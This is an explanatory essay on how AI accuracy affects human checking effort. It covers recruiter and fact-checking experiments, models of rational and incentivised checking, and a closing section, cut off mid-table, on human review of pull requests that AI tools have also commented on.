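If people check a machine less when it is more reliable, a more accurate machine might reduce their effort so much that their decisions get worse. Athey, Bryan and Gans argued from a theoretical model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an organisation that needs effort from its staff may do better to invest less in its AI's reliability. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a "sweet spot" in which an imperfect AI makes bad decisions often enough to keep people alert.

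Dell'Acqua reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) that professional recruiters given a weaker AI worked harder and judged job applications more accurately than those given a stronger one. The study is a working paper, and research from 2026 still cites the 2022 version.

### How the experiment worked

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, through an online freelancing platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. The job advert described the work as screening CVs for a large organisation. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which candidates to call for an interview, judging by maths ability alone. They could choose any number of candidates.

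The applications came from an international OECD survey that had tested adults' maths skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each "candidate" was at maths and could mark every decision as right or wrong. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

He randomly divided the recruiters into four groups. The first had no AI. The second had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, and the third had one that was right about 85% of the time. Software engineers had written both programs for an earlier experiment with the same survey data. The fourth group had a "perfect" AI that passed on the correct answers. Recruiters learned from the instructions how accurate their AI was.

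The recruiters all judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with whatever help their group received, and after each one they learned whether they had been right. They got no feedback on the remaining 32, and the main analysis uses only these. Dell'Acqua also excluded 19 recruiters who had failed a simple attention check, which left 162 people and 5,184 judgements. The 19 were spread evenly across the groups, and he reports that including them gave consistent results.

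Each application opened with the candidate's name and a set of buttons that revealed parts of the CV, such as education. Dell'Acqua measured effort by the clicks and seconds that the software counted. These show how much of the CV a recruiter opened and how long she spent on it, but not how carefully she read.

Here are the results, obtained by adding the estimated effect of each AI to the average of the group without one.

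| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

### Who worked harder

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds (50%) longer on each application than recruiters without AI. This difference is the clearest result in the experiment and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI also spent much longer than those with the stronger AI.

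The experiment provides no clear evidence of social loafing, although the paper's title suggests that the stronger AI made people less attentive. Recruiters with the stronger AI were only 1.4 seconds faster than those working without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from about five seconds faster to two seconds slower. The weaker AI made people take longer.

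It is also unclear what the recruiters did with the extra time. They didn't open significantly more of each CV, so they may have read the same sections more closely or spent the time deciding whether to believe the AI. The extra time also shrank, from 12.5 seconds on the first 16 scored applications to 7.8 on the last 16.

Recruiters with the perfect AI showed the least loafing. They knew it was right more than 99% of the time, so the sensible choice was to accept its advice without opening the CV. But they still clicked about eight times per application, took almost as long as people with no AI, and rejected 15% of its recommendations, which caused nearly all their mistakes.

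### Who was more accurate

Recruiters with the weaker AI made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the stronger AI, but the difference is far from statistically significant (p = .52). The weaker AI could plausibly have made recruiters anywhere from two points less accurate to four points more accurate than the stronger one.

Dell'Acqua's other measure combines accuracy with confidence. Recruiters rated how sure they were of each decision on a five-step scale, which gave a score from 1 (extremely confident and wrong) to 10 (extremely confident and right). Recruiters with the weaker AI scored 0.21 points higher. The p-value was .06, or .05 after further adjustment for experience and for accuracy on the first four applications.

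Most of that lead must come from confidence rather than better decisions. Correcting a wrong decision raises its score by at most 9 points, so one more correct decision in a hundred adds at most 0.09 to the average. Recruiters with the weaker AI may have been surer when they were right or less sure when they were wrong. That could help an employer who considers recruiters' confidence, but it doesn't change which candidates get an interview.

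Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker AI and that experienced recruiters accounted for most of its benefit, but the evidence for both claims is thin. Recruiters with the weaker AI made 3.3 percentage points more correct decisions than those with no AI in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 points more in the second, so their advantage did not grow. The weaker AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points among recruiters who said they had considerable experience and by 0.4 points among the rest, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

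### Why a better machine could lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua's model shows how the effect could arise. Each candidate is either good or bad, and a recruiter initially believes a candidate is good with probability *p*. A machine with precision *a* then gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates receive scores with probability density *a·s*^(*a*−1), and bad ones with density *a*·(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1). When *a* is 1, every score is equally likely for both, so the score is useless. As *a* increases, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and bad candidates' scores towards 0.

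After seeing the score, the recruiter updates her belief that the candidate is good, using Bayes' rule:

*P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]*

She can now accept the more likely answer or put in the effort to investigate. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. Investigating guarantees a correct decision, but the effort reduces her payoff by *C*, which is less than ½, leaving her with 1 − *C*. Accepting the more likely answer is worth the larger of *P* and 1 − *P*. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

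A more precise machine gives better advice, but it also makes the recruiter confident enough to skip more investigations. She is always right if the machine is useless, because she investigates every candidate, or if it is perfect, because she can accept all its advice without investigating. Between these extremes, she accepts some advice that is very likely to be right but is occasionally wrong. Her decisions therefore become less accurate and then more accurate as the machine improves.

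Suppose that half of the candidates are good and investigating costs 0.1, so the recruiter investigates unless she is at least 90% sure. When *a* is 2, *P* equals *s* and all scores are equally common. She accepts the machine's answer when the score is below 0.1 or above 0.9, which covers a fifth of the candidates. She misjudges 5% of those, or 1% of all candidates. When *a* is 3, she accepts the machine's answer when the score is below 0.25 or above 0.75. She then investigates only 41% of candidates, down from 80%, and misjudges 1.6% of all candidates.

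The fourth column below shows the same calculation for other machines, assuming that effort guarantees a correct answer. The last column shows the result if the recruiter instead relies on her own judgement when she investigates and is right 80% of the time.

| Precision (*a*) | Machine alone is right | Recruiter investigates | Final decisions correct, if investigating always works | Final decisions correct, if investigating works 80% of the time |
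|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 83% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% | 91% |
| 4 | 94% | 20% | 98.9% | 95% |
| 6 | 98% | 5% | 99.6% | 99% |

(The third column applies to a recruiter whose investigations always work.)

Machines with a precision of 2 and 3 are about as accurate as the two imperfect AIs in the experiment. Even in Dell'Acqua's version of the model, raising the machine's precision from 2 to 3 lowers final accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, although the recruiter investigates half as often. The loss is small because she skips an investigation only when the machine is very likely to be right.

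If investigating works only 80% of the time, the same improvement in the machine raises final accuracy from 83% to 91%. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that effort doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and notes that a more realistic model would give a J-shaped curve instead of a U-shaped one, with accuracy dipping only a little before it rises. In this example, the dip is about half a percentage point and occurs only with machines that are right less than about two thirds of the time. His recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI, so the more realistic model fits them better, and under it the stronger AI should have helped more.

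The assumption also means distrust of the machine can never do harm in the model, because a suspicious recruiter investigates more and investigation always works. In the experiment, distrust lowered the accuracy of recruiters with the perfect AI by about 15 percentage points.

### The recruiters did worse than their AI

The behavioural scientist Jason Collins objected that Dell'Acqua compared the wrong things. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Collins calculated the same percentages of correct decisions as in the first table above and compared them with each AI's accuracy on its own. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right 75.4% of the time, about as often as that AI alone. Recruiters with the stronger AI were right 74.4% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. Collins concluded that firms should take recruiters out of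 simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with no AI. A popular version of the finding, which Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, instead describes their decisions as worse.

The agreement rates help show what went wrong. Each decision was yes or no, so rejecting the AI's advice was right exactly when the AI was wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains why the agreement rate alone reveals little about accuracy. If an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds, they could be right every time or only a third of the time, depending on which advice they reject.

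In every 100 applications, the stronger AI would make 15 mistakes. Recruiters rejected its advice about 26 times and made 74 correct decisions, so they corrected about 8 of its mistakes and overruled it about 18 times when it was right. They would have made 85 correct decisions if they had accepted all of its advice.

The same arithmetic gives an implausible result for the weaker AI. To be right 75 times in 100 while following it only 53 times, recruiters would have had to correct about 24 of its 25 mistakes and overrule it 23 times when it was right. People who are right 72% of the time on their own could hardly catch almost every mistake. Even if they had ignored the AI completely, and their mistakes were unrelated to its own, they would have agreed with it about 61 times. Perhaps the AI was right less than 75% of the time on these applications, or "following" it meant more than reaching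 the same decision. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 53% is weak evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI thought more independently.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than whichever was better alone. In one example, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, while together they were right 69% of the time.

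Pride may be one reason experienced recruiters overrule an AI. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate, but some still replaced its recommendations with their own answers, which were right only about a quarter of the time. The paper compares them to workers who choose harder tasks to look or feel expert. If recruiters have similar motives, trying harder to form an independent opinion would make their decisions worse.

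### Accuracy or wording

Collins's other objection is to the instructions. Recruiters with the stronger AI read that it had performed "very well", that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates, and that it had made "a few" mistakes on close calls. Recruiters with the weaker AI read "well", "pleased" and "some" instead. The two groups were also given different accuracy figures. Any of these differences might have made people take longer.

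Collins suspects that the 75% and 85% figures made no difference, because people rarely respond differently to numbers in that range. He would like to see a replication that tests different combinations of wording and figures. If describing the stronger AI more cautiously made people as careful as they were with the weaker one, a firm could keep the better AI and change the description.

Recruiters could also judge the AI on eight practice applications, but these could hardly have shown them the difference in accuracy. On average, an AI that is 85% accurate gets about seven of the eight right, and one that is 75% accurate gets six. The extra time was therefore probably due more to what recruiters had read about the AI than to what they had seen it do.

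Telling people how accurate an AI is can change what they do if the figure surprises them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to read transcripts of an old television game show and work out which of three contestants was telling the truth. After guessing, participants saw an AI's answers and could switch to them. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, but only some participants learned how accurate it was.

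When people weren't told the AI's accuracy, they relied on the worst AI enough to do worse than they had by themselves. When they knew its accuracy, they relied on it less and the loss disappeared. Disclosing the best AI's accuracy made little difference, because that AI was about as good as people had expected. These gaps in accuracy are much wider than the one between 75% and 85%, so the experiment doesn't refute Collins's suspicion about the recruiters.

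The best AI also improved people's final answers. But participants made their guesses before they saw the AI's answers, so the AI's quality could not affect how hard they tried at first. The experiment therefore could not detect the loss of effort in Dell'Acqua's model.

### Whether to choose a weaker AI

The experiment does not justify giving recruiters a less accurate AI. Recruiters took much longer with the weaker AI and made about the same percentage of correct decisions. Collins expects the effects on time and effort to replicate better than the effect on accuracy, and the figures support his view. Dell'Acqua concluded that the best joint performance "may require" a lower-quality AI, but he also suggested designing AI to keep people engaged instead of simply making it worse. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* also stresses that he does not recommend just using worse models.

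The task also gave recruiters little chance to improve their decisions by paying closer attention. Dell'Acqua argues that human effort matters most when people have information that the AI lacks. His recruiters saw only part of each candidate's record, from the same survey that the engineers had used to build the AIs. The recruiters could not phone a candidate, set a maths test or draw on knowledge of a particular team. In real hiring, recruiters can find out more, so extra effort might correct more of an AI's mistakes.

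A larger experiment found that people's effort fell, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of better information. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with access to a web search and an AI's estimate of the probability. People took about 40% less time when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was 50%. Some of that difference may be because the AI's estimates were most certain for easy statements.

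Even so, people were right 73.5% of the time when they saw the AI's estimates. Agarwal and colleagues predicted from the pattern of results that accuracy would fall to 67.3% without the estimates, and a second experiment confirmed that people did significantly worse without them. The researchers found no sign that hiding or blurring the AI's most confident estimates would help. Their participants used a single AI whose certainty varied, whereas Dell'Acqua compared two AIs. But if people relaxed so much that better information made them less accurate, withholding some of it should have improved their results.

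A less accurate AI could be a better partner for reasons unrelated to effort. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers a person who either accepts an AI's answer or solves the problem herself. Her results depend on whether she can tell when to accept the answer. An AI that makes slightly more mistakes may be more useful to her if those mistakes are easier to predict.

Less accurate advice improves results only if people's extra effort catches more additional mistakes than the lower accuracy adds. In the circuit-board experiment, if a worse robot made the students who followed it search as well as those working alone, they would overlook 15% of its misses instead of 34%. The worse robot could then miss up to about 11% of all defects, compared with 5% for the better robot, without letting more defects escape overall. If it missed 15%, more would escape despite the students'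 better searching. Nobody has tested whether a worse robot would have that effect on them, and an employer would also have to pay for any extra time they took.

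## When checking less is rational

Checking takes time, so it pays only if it catches enough costly errors. Suppose *p* is the chance that a machine's output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

*p × d × L > c*

The left-hand side is the loss that the check prevents on average.

Most of these numbers come from the circuit-board experiment. The robot missed 5 defects on 320 boards, so *p* is about 1.6%. Students working alone found 85% of those defects and by the end spent about 11 seconds on each board. At $20 an hour, 11 seconds of an inspector's time cost about 6 cents.

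Suppose the boards go into a toy, and replacing a faulty one costs $2. Each 6-cent check then prevents an average loss of less than 3 cents, so the inspector is right to skip it. If the boards go into a heart monitor and a fault costs $5,000, the same check prevents an average loss of about $66, and skipping it is careless. The check starts to pay for itself when a fault costs about $4.60. An observer who saw only how briefly the inspector looked could not tell whether the inspector was being sensible or careless.

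The same reasoning applies to how carefully people look. Students working after the robot found 66% of the defects it missed, compared with 85% for students working alone. Closing that gap would be worth about half a cent per toy board and $15 per heart-monitor board.

A check can also do harm if the checker overturns a correct answer. If that happens with probability *h*, and costs as much as missing an error, the check is worthwhile only when

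*p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × h × L*

Recruiters with the stronger AI wrongly overruled it more often than they corrected it, so their second opinion would not have been worth having even if it had taken no effort.

### Judging how often the machine is wrong

People usually have to estimate *p* from experience. Suppose an inspector initially considers every possible rate of missed defects equally likely. After *n* boards without a miss, she should estimate the chance of a miss on the next board as 1/(*n* + 2). The Berlin students saw 240 such boards, which gives an estimate of 0.4%. The robot then missed a defect on about 6% of the last 80 boards, 15 times that estimate.

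A student could therefore have had good reasons to check less and still have missed defects. Experimenters often show people a machine's perfect record and then make the machine fail, but that design can't distinguish careless trust from a reasonable inference that turned out to be wrong.

Experience can also mislead people, because they learn only about the errors they notice. Someone who notices two thirds of a machine's errors will think its error rate is 2% when it is actually 3%. That seems to justify less checking, which leads her to notice even fewer errors. In the model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), workers' misjudgments of what an AI can do affect whether a more capable AI improves the joint result.

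### Complacent compared with what

Before calling people complacent, a researcher has to work out how much monitoring the error rate and the stakes warranted. A missed failure isn't enough evidence, because a pilot can look at only one instrument at a time. Even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails.

Most of the experiments on shared checking instead compare people with a partner to people working alone. In the simulated chemical plant, people working alone checked 78% of diagnoses and people with a partner checked a smaller share, but this doesn't show which rate was closer to the right one. The automation never failed, so in hindsight every check was unnecessary. In a real plant where a wrong diagnosis could cause an explosion, even 78% might be far too low.

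*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a benchmark by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulator where one of several tasks is automated. It then scores how participants in earlier experiments actually divided theirs. Those with constant, highly reliable automation scored worse, which is better evidence of poor monitoring than a count of missed failures.

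But the best strategy in that model didn't depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas under the checking rule a check becomes less valuable as *p* falls. Anyone using such a benchmark therefore needs to justify the costs it assumes.

### When the checker bears only part of the loss

The person who does the checking rarely pays for the errors that escape. If she bears only a share *b* of the loss, checking is worthwhile for her when

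*p × d × b × L > c*

Suppose the heart-monitor inspector earns a fixed amount per board, so that 11 seconds of checking costs her 6 cents in earnings. She gains by checking if a missed defect costs her personally at least $4.60, which is less than a thousandth of the $5,000 loss. An awkward conversation with a supervisor might be enough. But if nobody can trace the fault to her, *b* is close to zero, and she gains by skipping a check that would save the factory $66 on average.

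Hourly pay also shifts the cost of her time to the factory, leaving her mainly with the tedium. She might spend longer checking the toy boards than is worthwhile for the factory, or look at the heart-monitor boards for the full 11 seconds without concentrating.

If a colleague also checks the work and independently finds 80% of the errors, only the remaining 20% depend on the inspector. Her check is then worth a fifth as much to the factory, which can justify less checking from the factory's point of view. The colleague may also share the blame for an escaped error, which lowers *b*, but this justifies less checking only from the inspector's point of view.

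Loafing and rational reliance can overlap. An inspector who works less hard because a colleague shares the job is loafing by definition, but she may also be making the right decision if the circuit boards she checks go into toys, where a missed defect would probably do little harm. To find out whether sharing responsibility lowers effort by itself, experimenters have to keep the value of each check the same whether people work alone or share the job.

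### Why better AI can make checking more expensive

An employer can raise the checker's stake by paying her for good results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human–AI contracting paradox. In their model, as described in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), a worker can combine an AI's help with effort she would rather avoid, and the employer pays her according to her output.

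Suppose a check costs the worker $1 in effort (*c*) and finds 80% of the AI's errors (*d*). If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, she needs a bonus of *c / (p × d)* for each error she finds to make checking worthwhile. That is $12.50 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $125 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,250 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

These bonuses are large, but they need not raise the firm's average cost. At a 0.1% error rate, the worker earns $1,250 about once in 1,250 checks, so the firm still pays an average of $1 per item. But the firm must be able to prove which errors she caught, and she must be willing to do hundreds of checks without a reward.

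The cost rises sharply if the firm can observe only whether the final output is correct, because it then has to offer the same bonus for every correct output, including the vast majority that the AI got right by itself. At a 0.1% error rate, it would pay almost $1,250 per item for a dollar's worth of effort.

Suppose each escaped error costs the firm $10,000. The table adds the average loss from escaped errors to the worker's pay, assuming the firm pays for correct outputs.

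| AI error rate | Payment needed per correct output | Cost per item with checking | Cost per item without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $212 | $1,000 |
| 2.5% | $50 | $100 | $250 |
| 1.5% | $83 | $113 | $150 |
| 1% | $125 | $145 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1,252 | $10 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 2.5% to 1.5%, the firm's lowest possible cost rises from $100 to $113, so it would rather have the less reliable AI. At 1%, the firm does best to stop paying for checks, even though each check costs only $1 in effort and prevents an average loss of $80. If the AI improves much further, the firm is better off without a checker than it ever was before.

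The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says a firm in this position might rationally limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

It also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time overall, but all its errors fall in a recognisable 5% of cases. Its error rate in those cases is 20%, so the bonus needed there is $6.25 instead of $125, and nobody needs to check the rest.

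### What the paradox assumes

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version and treat Bastani and Cachon's results as a special case. Their own model rests on these assumptions:

- The employer cannot see how much effort the worker makes.
- Pay depends only on whether outputs are correct, and it can't be negative.
- The worker knows the AI's error rate and how likely she is to catch an error at each level of effort.
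- She chooses her effort to get the best balance of pay and effort, and cares about nothing else.

If a worker is indifferent to risk and her pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct output, the expected payment needed to keep her checking grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the minimum expected payment by 100.

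Yin and colleagues show that even under more complicated pay schemes, the payment must grow without limit as the AI approaches perfection, if pay depends only on accuracy. But for a worker who is indifferent to risk, the minimum they prove for such schemes grows much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*, and only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. How serious the paradox is in practice therefore depends on which pay schemes an employer can use. Yin and colleagues propose avoiding it altogether by planting known AI errors and paying workers to find them.

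If negative pay were allowed, the firm could fine the worker $1,250 for each escaped error and make her check without paying a large bonus for every correct output. But few workers would accept such a contract, and many could not pay the fine.

The weakest assumption may be that people care only about pay and effort. The recruiters with the perfect AI kept opening CVs, although they had nothing to gain. Habit, pride and a sense of duty can keep people checking when they have no financial reason to. The Wharton Initiative argues that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. An experiment with 44 applications is too short to refute that, but it suggests that effort may fall more slowly than a purely financial model predicts.

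### When small differences in skill change everything

The paradox concerns one worker whose AI improves, whereas *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) compares workers who have the same AI but differ in how well they check it. Each worker decides how many tasks to give the AI and how hard to check its output. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

A worker's net gain per delegated task is the same however many tasks she delegates. She should therefore delegate every task if the gain is positive and none if it is negative. A slight improvement in her checking can raise the gain from just below zero to just above it.

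Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with an AI that gets 65% of tasks right and workers who get 75% right alone. Suppose two such workers do the task at the same moderately low cost. If they checked the AI's work with full effort, one would find 40% of its errors and the other 42%. Under the illustration's values, the first worker does every task by hand, while the second delegates every task and checks the output with about three quarters of full effort. Their accuracy is nearly the same, at 75% and 74%.

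Larger differences in skill also affect the results. The next table repeats the illustration for workers who find the task twice as hard to do by hand. With full effort, the poor checker would find 17% of the AI's errors and the good checker 62%. The last two rows measure net benefit on the model's scale.

| | Either worker without AI | Poor checker with AI | Good checker with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
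| Tasks given to the AI | None | All | All |
| AI errors found | – | None | 54% |
| Correct results | 75% | 65% | 79% |
| Net benefit to the worker | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Net benefit to the employer | 6.9 | 4.9 | 8.3 |

The worker who is bad at checking doesn't check at all, because she would find too few errors to justify the effort. She gains by delegating everything, since the work she saves is worth more to her than the drop in accuracy, but her employer loses. We can explain her choice without assuming that she is lazy or trusts the AI too much. An average across both workers would hide that the AI helped one and harmed the other's results.

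The sharp jumps occur only if workers can choose how much to delegate and each delegated task brings the same net gain. The inspectors in the circuit-board experiment had no such choice, so this model can't explain why some of them missed far more defects than others. It fits jobs in which people can decide whether to use AI.

Aouad and colleagues identify another way that rational choices about effort can make results worse. In their model, an AI can become more helpful when it works without failing less often. Workers respond by doing less themselves, so they have less to fall back on when it fails.

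Suppose *h* hours of work on a report give it a quality of 10*h* − *h*²/2 points, so each further hour adds less, and the worker thinks another hour is worth the effort only if it adds at least 2 points. Alone, she stops after 8 hours and produces a report worth 48 points. Then she gets an AI that has an 80% chance of doing the equivalent of 5 hours' work and a 20% chance of contributing nothing. She must choose her own hours before she finds out whether the AI has contributed.

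The AI saves her 4 hours on average, so she works for 4 hours. The report is worth 49.5 points when the AI succeeds and 32 when it fails, an average of 46. If the AI instead does 7 hours' work and fails just as often, she cuts her own work to 2.4 hours, and average quality falls to 44. She is still better off, because the time she saves is worth more to her than the lost quality. Aouad and colleagues show that more helpful AI lowers average quality only when the returns to further work diminish in a particular way.

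### How much AI advice displaced fact-checkers' effort

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much AI advice displaced people's own research. In their second Wikipedia fact-checking experiment, each person judged some statements with the AI's estimate and others without it. The researchers chose at random which statements each person saw with the estimate, so differences in difficulty should average out.

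| Average per statement | Without the AI's estimate | With the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 48.3 s | 44.6 s |
| Said they used an outside source | 69% | 63% |
| Clicked the search link | 42% | 37% |
| Correct answers | 68.9% | 72.3% |

The August 2026 version of the paper reports that effort fell by 9% to 11%. The two measures of research fell by that much, but time spent fell by only about 8%. The 8% is an average, and there was a 40% gap in time between the AI's most and least certain statements.

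It made sense for participants to spend less time on statements the AI was more certain about. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that grew with their accuracy. Leaving the prize aside, when the AI was 95% sure, even a perfect check would raise their expected bonus by less than 2 cents per statement. When the AI was 50% sure, participants got 62% of the answers right, which was worth about 4 cents more per statement than guessing.

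The larger problem was how people used the answers they had researched. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues would automate these cases and send people only the ones in between, along with the AI's estimate.

In the second experiment, this arrangement was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people decided everything with the AI's help. It also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20. The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time, so people still added some accuracy. Hiding the AI's estimate on the cases left to people made no significant difference, because an uncertain estimate tells them little.

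Agarwal and colleagues attribute people's failure to follow the AI almost entirely to overconfidence in their own information, and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The lost effort only slightly affected the quality of people's own information. Telling these fact-checkers to try harder would therefore not have addressed the main cause of their errors.

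The cut-offs apply to this task, in which accepting a false statement is no worse than rejecting a true one. An organisation that considered one mistake worse than the other would choose different cut-offs. The cut-offs also depend on the AI. The experiments used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but would be negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

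### Telling loafing from reliance

To isolate loafing, an experimenter can keep the machine's accuracy, the stakes and the partner's contribution the same, and change only whether anyone can judge a person's own work. If people check less when their own work can't be judged, the value of the check can't explain the difference. Cymek's 2018 control-room experiments meet this standard, although the partners were supposedly human rather than AI. People with the same kind of partner checked less when they expected only a team evaluation.

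The circuit-board experiment does not isolate the effect of responsibility, because the robot changed other things besides the students' responsibility for the boards. The criminal justice experiments with a human approver come closer to the right comparison for AI, but their main result was about accuracy, which can stay the same while effort changes.

A test of reliance would instead vary the machine's accuracy while keeping one person solely responsible. If responsibility were shared, a drop in effort could also be loafing, because the collective effort model predicts that people try less beside a more capable partner. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters came close to this test, but it varied the wording of the instructions as well as the AI's accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues varied their AI's accuracy more widely, but could not measure its effect on effort.

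Agarwal and colleagues come closest to isolating reliance on the AI. Their participants worked alone for the same rewards, and the randomised comparison changed only what they learned from the AI. Effort fell by roughly a tenth, which is good evidence that participants relied on it.

Neither test can show whether people checked too little. That requires comparing how often they checked with the best possible rate, as in the flight-simulator model. Agarwal and colleagues compared people's answers with the best achievable accuracy but did not assign a value to participants' time, so they can conclude that people gave the AI too little weight but not that people spent too long checking it.

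A new version of the circuit-board experiment could combine all three tests. The researchers would tell every student the robot's true miss rate, which would be high for some and low for others. Each student would earn a fixed amount for every defect she found that the robot had missed and lose a little for each second she spent checking, so the researchers could calculate the best amount of checking. Half the students in each group would expect the experimenter to review their individual results, and the others would know that nobody could separate their work from the robot's. A difference in checking between those halves would be loafing, because the pay for finding a defect would be the same in both.

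## Human review of pull requests that an AI has also reviewed

Programmers who share a codebase usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the project. In many projects, an AI tool now comments first. The human reviewer is then in much the same position as the inspector who follows the robot, because another checker has already gone over the work and left visible comments.

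### What happens when the AI comments first

The author opens the pull request, and automated tests start. An AI tool then posts comments on particular lines, sometimes with replacement code that the author can accept directly. The author acts on some of these comments and dismisses or ignores the rest. A colleague reads the description, the changed lines and usually the AI's comments, and may also run the code. She then adds her own comments and either approves the change or asks for more work.

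A reviewer can save effort by skimming the lines without an AI comment, keeping minor doubts to herself, trusting the automated tests instead of running the code, or approving the change without reading it. GitHub, the site that hosts the projects in the studies below, shows her comments and her approval but not what she read, so an approval after an hour's reading looks the same as one after ten seconds. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company. One said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" pull requests.

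Most studies of project records compare pull requests written by AI agents with those written by humans. These studies give only indirect evidence about loafing alongside an AI reviewer, because people may review a change differently when an AI wrote it, whether or not an AI has also checked it.

### Changes that an AI wrote

Most agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects have no recorded review by a human or an AI. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars and found no review comments on 61.38%. Agents wrote 72% of the comments on the rest, and a human commented on 16% of all the agent-written pull requests.

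Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, so maintainers may have read and approved some of the other 84% silently. The result depends heavily on the choice of projects. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of the agent-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. Humans commented on almost the same share of each, 30% and 31%.

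About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written changes. When these instructions and messages to other automated tools are excluded, agent-written pull requests received an average of 0.43 human comments, compared with 0.74 for human-written ones. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks". Reviewers can also read code closely before giving an agent an instruction, and Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people read agent-written code less carefully.

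Reviewers may also decide that some changes don't deserve their time. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents were willing to review AI-written pull requests in principle, but their willingness to review a particular one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it. A reviewer who skips a change because it lacks these things is rationing effort rather than relying on another checker.

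*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested the effect of AI authorship separately from differences in the code itself. Participants reviewed short files with planted faults while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Some saw a label attributing parts of the code to a fictional AI tool, and others saw the same parts without the label. Participants gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent more time on it. This counts against the idea that reviewers become careless when they believe an AI wrote the code, but the AI in this experiment was presented as an author, not a fellow checker.

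### Changes that an AI reviewed

Duma and colleagues' published counts allow a rough comparison between pull requests with and without AI comments. The table gives the share of pull requests on which a human commented, and covers only projects with both kinds of author.

| Who wrote the change | An AI commented | No AI commented |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 29% of 2,730 | 32% of 2,844 |
| An AI agent | 37% of 6,283 | 17% of 3,333 |

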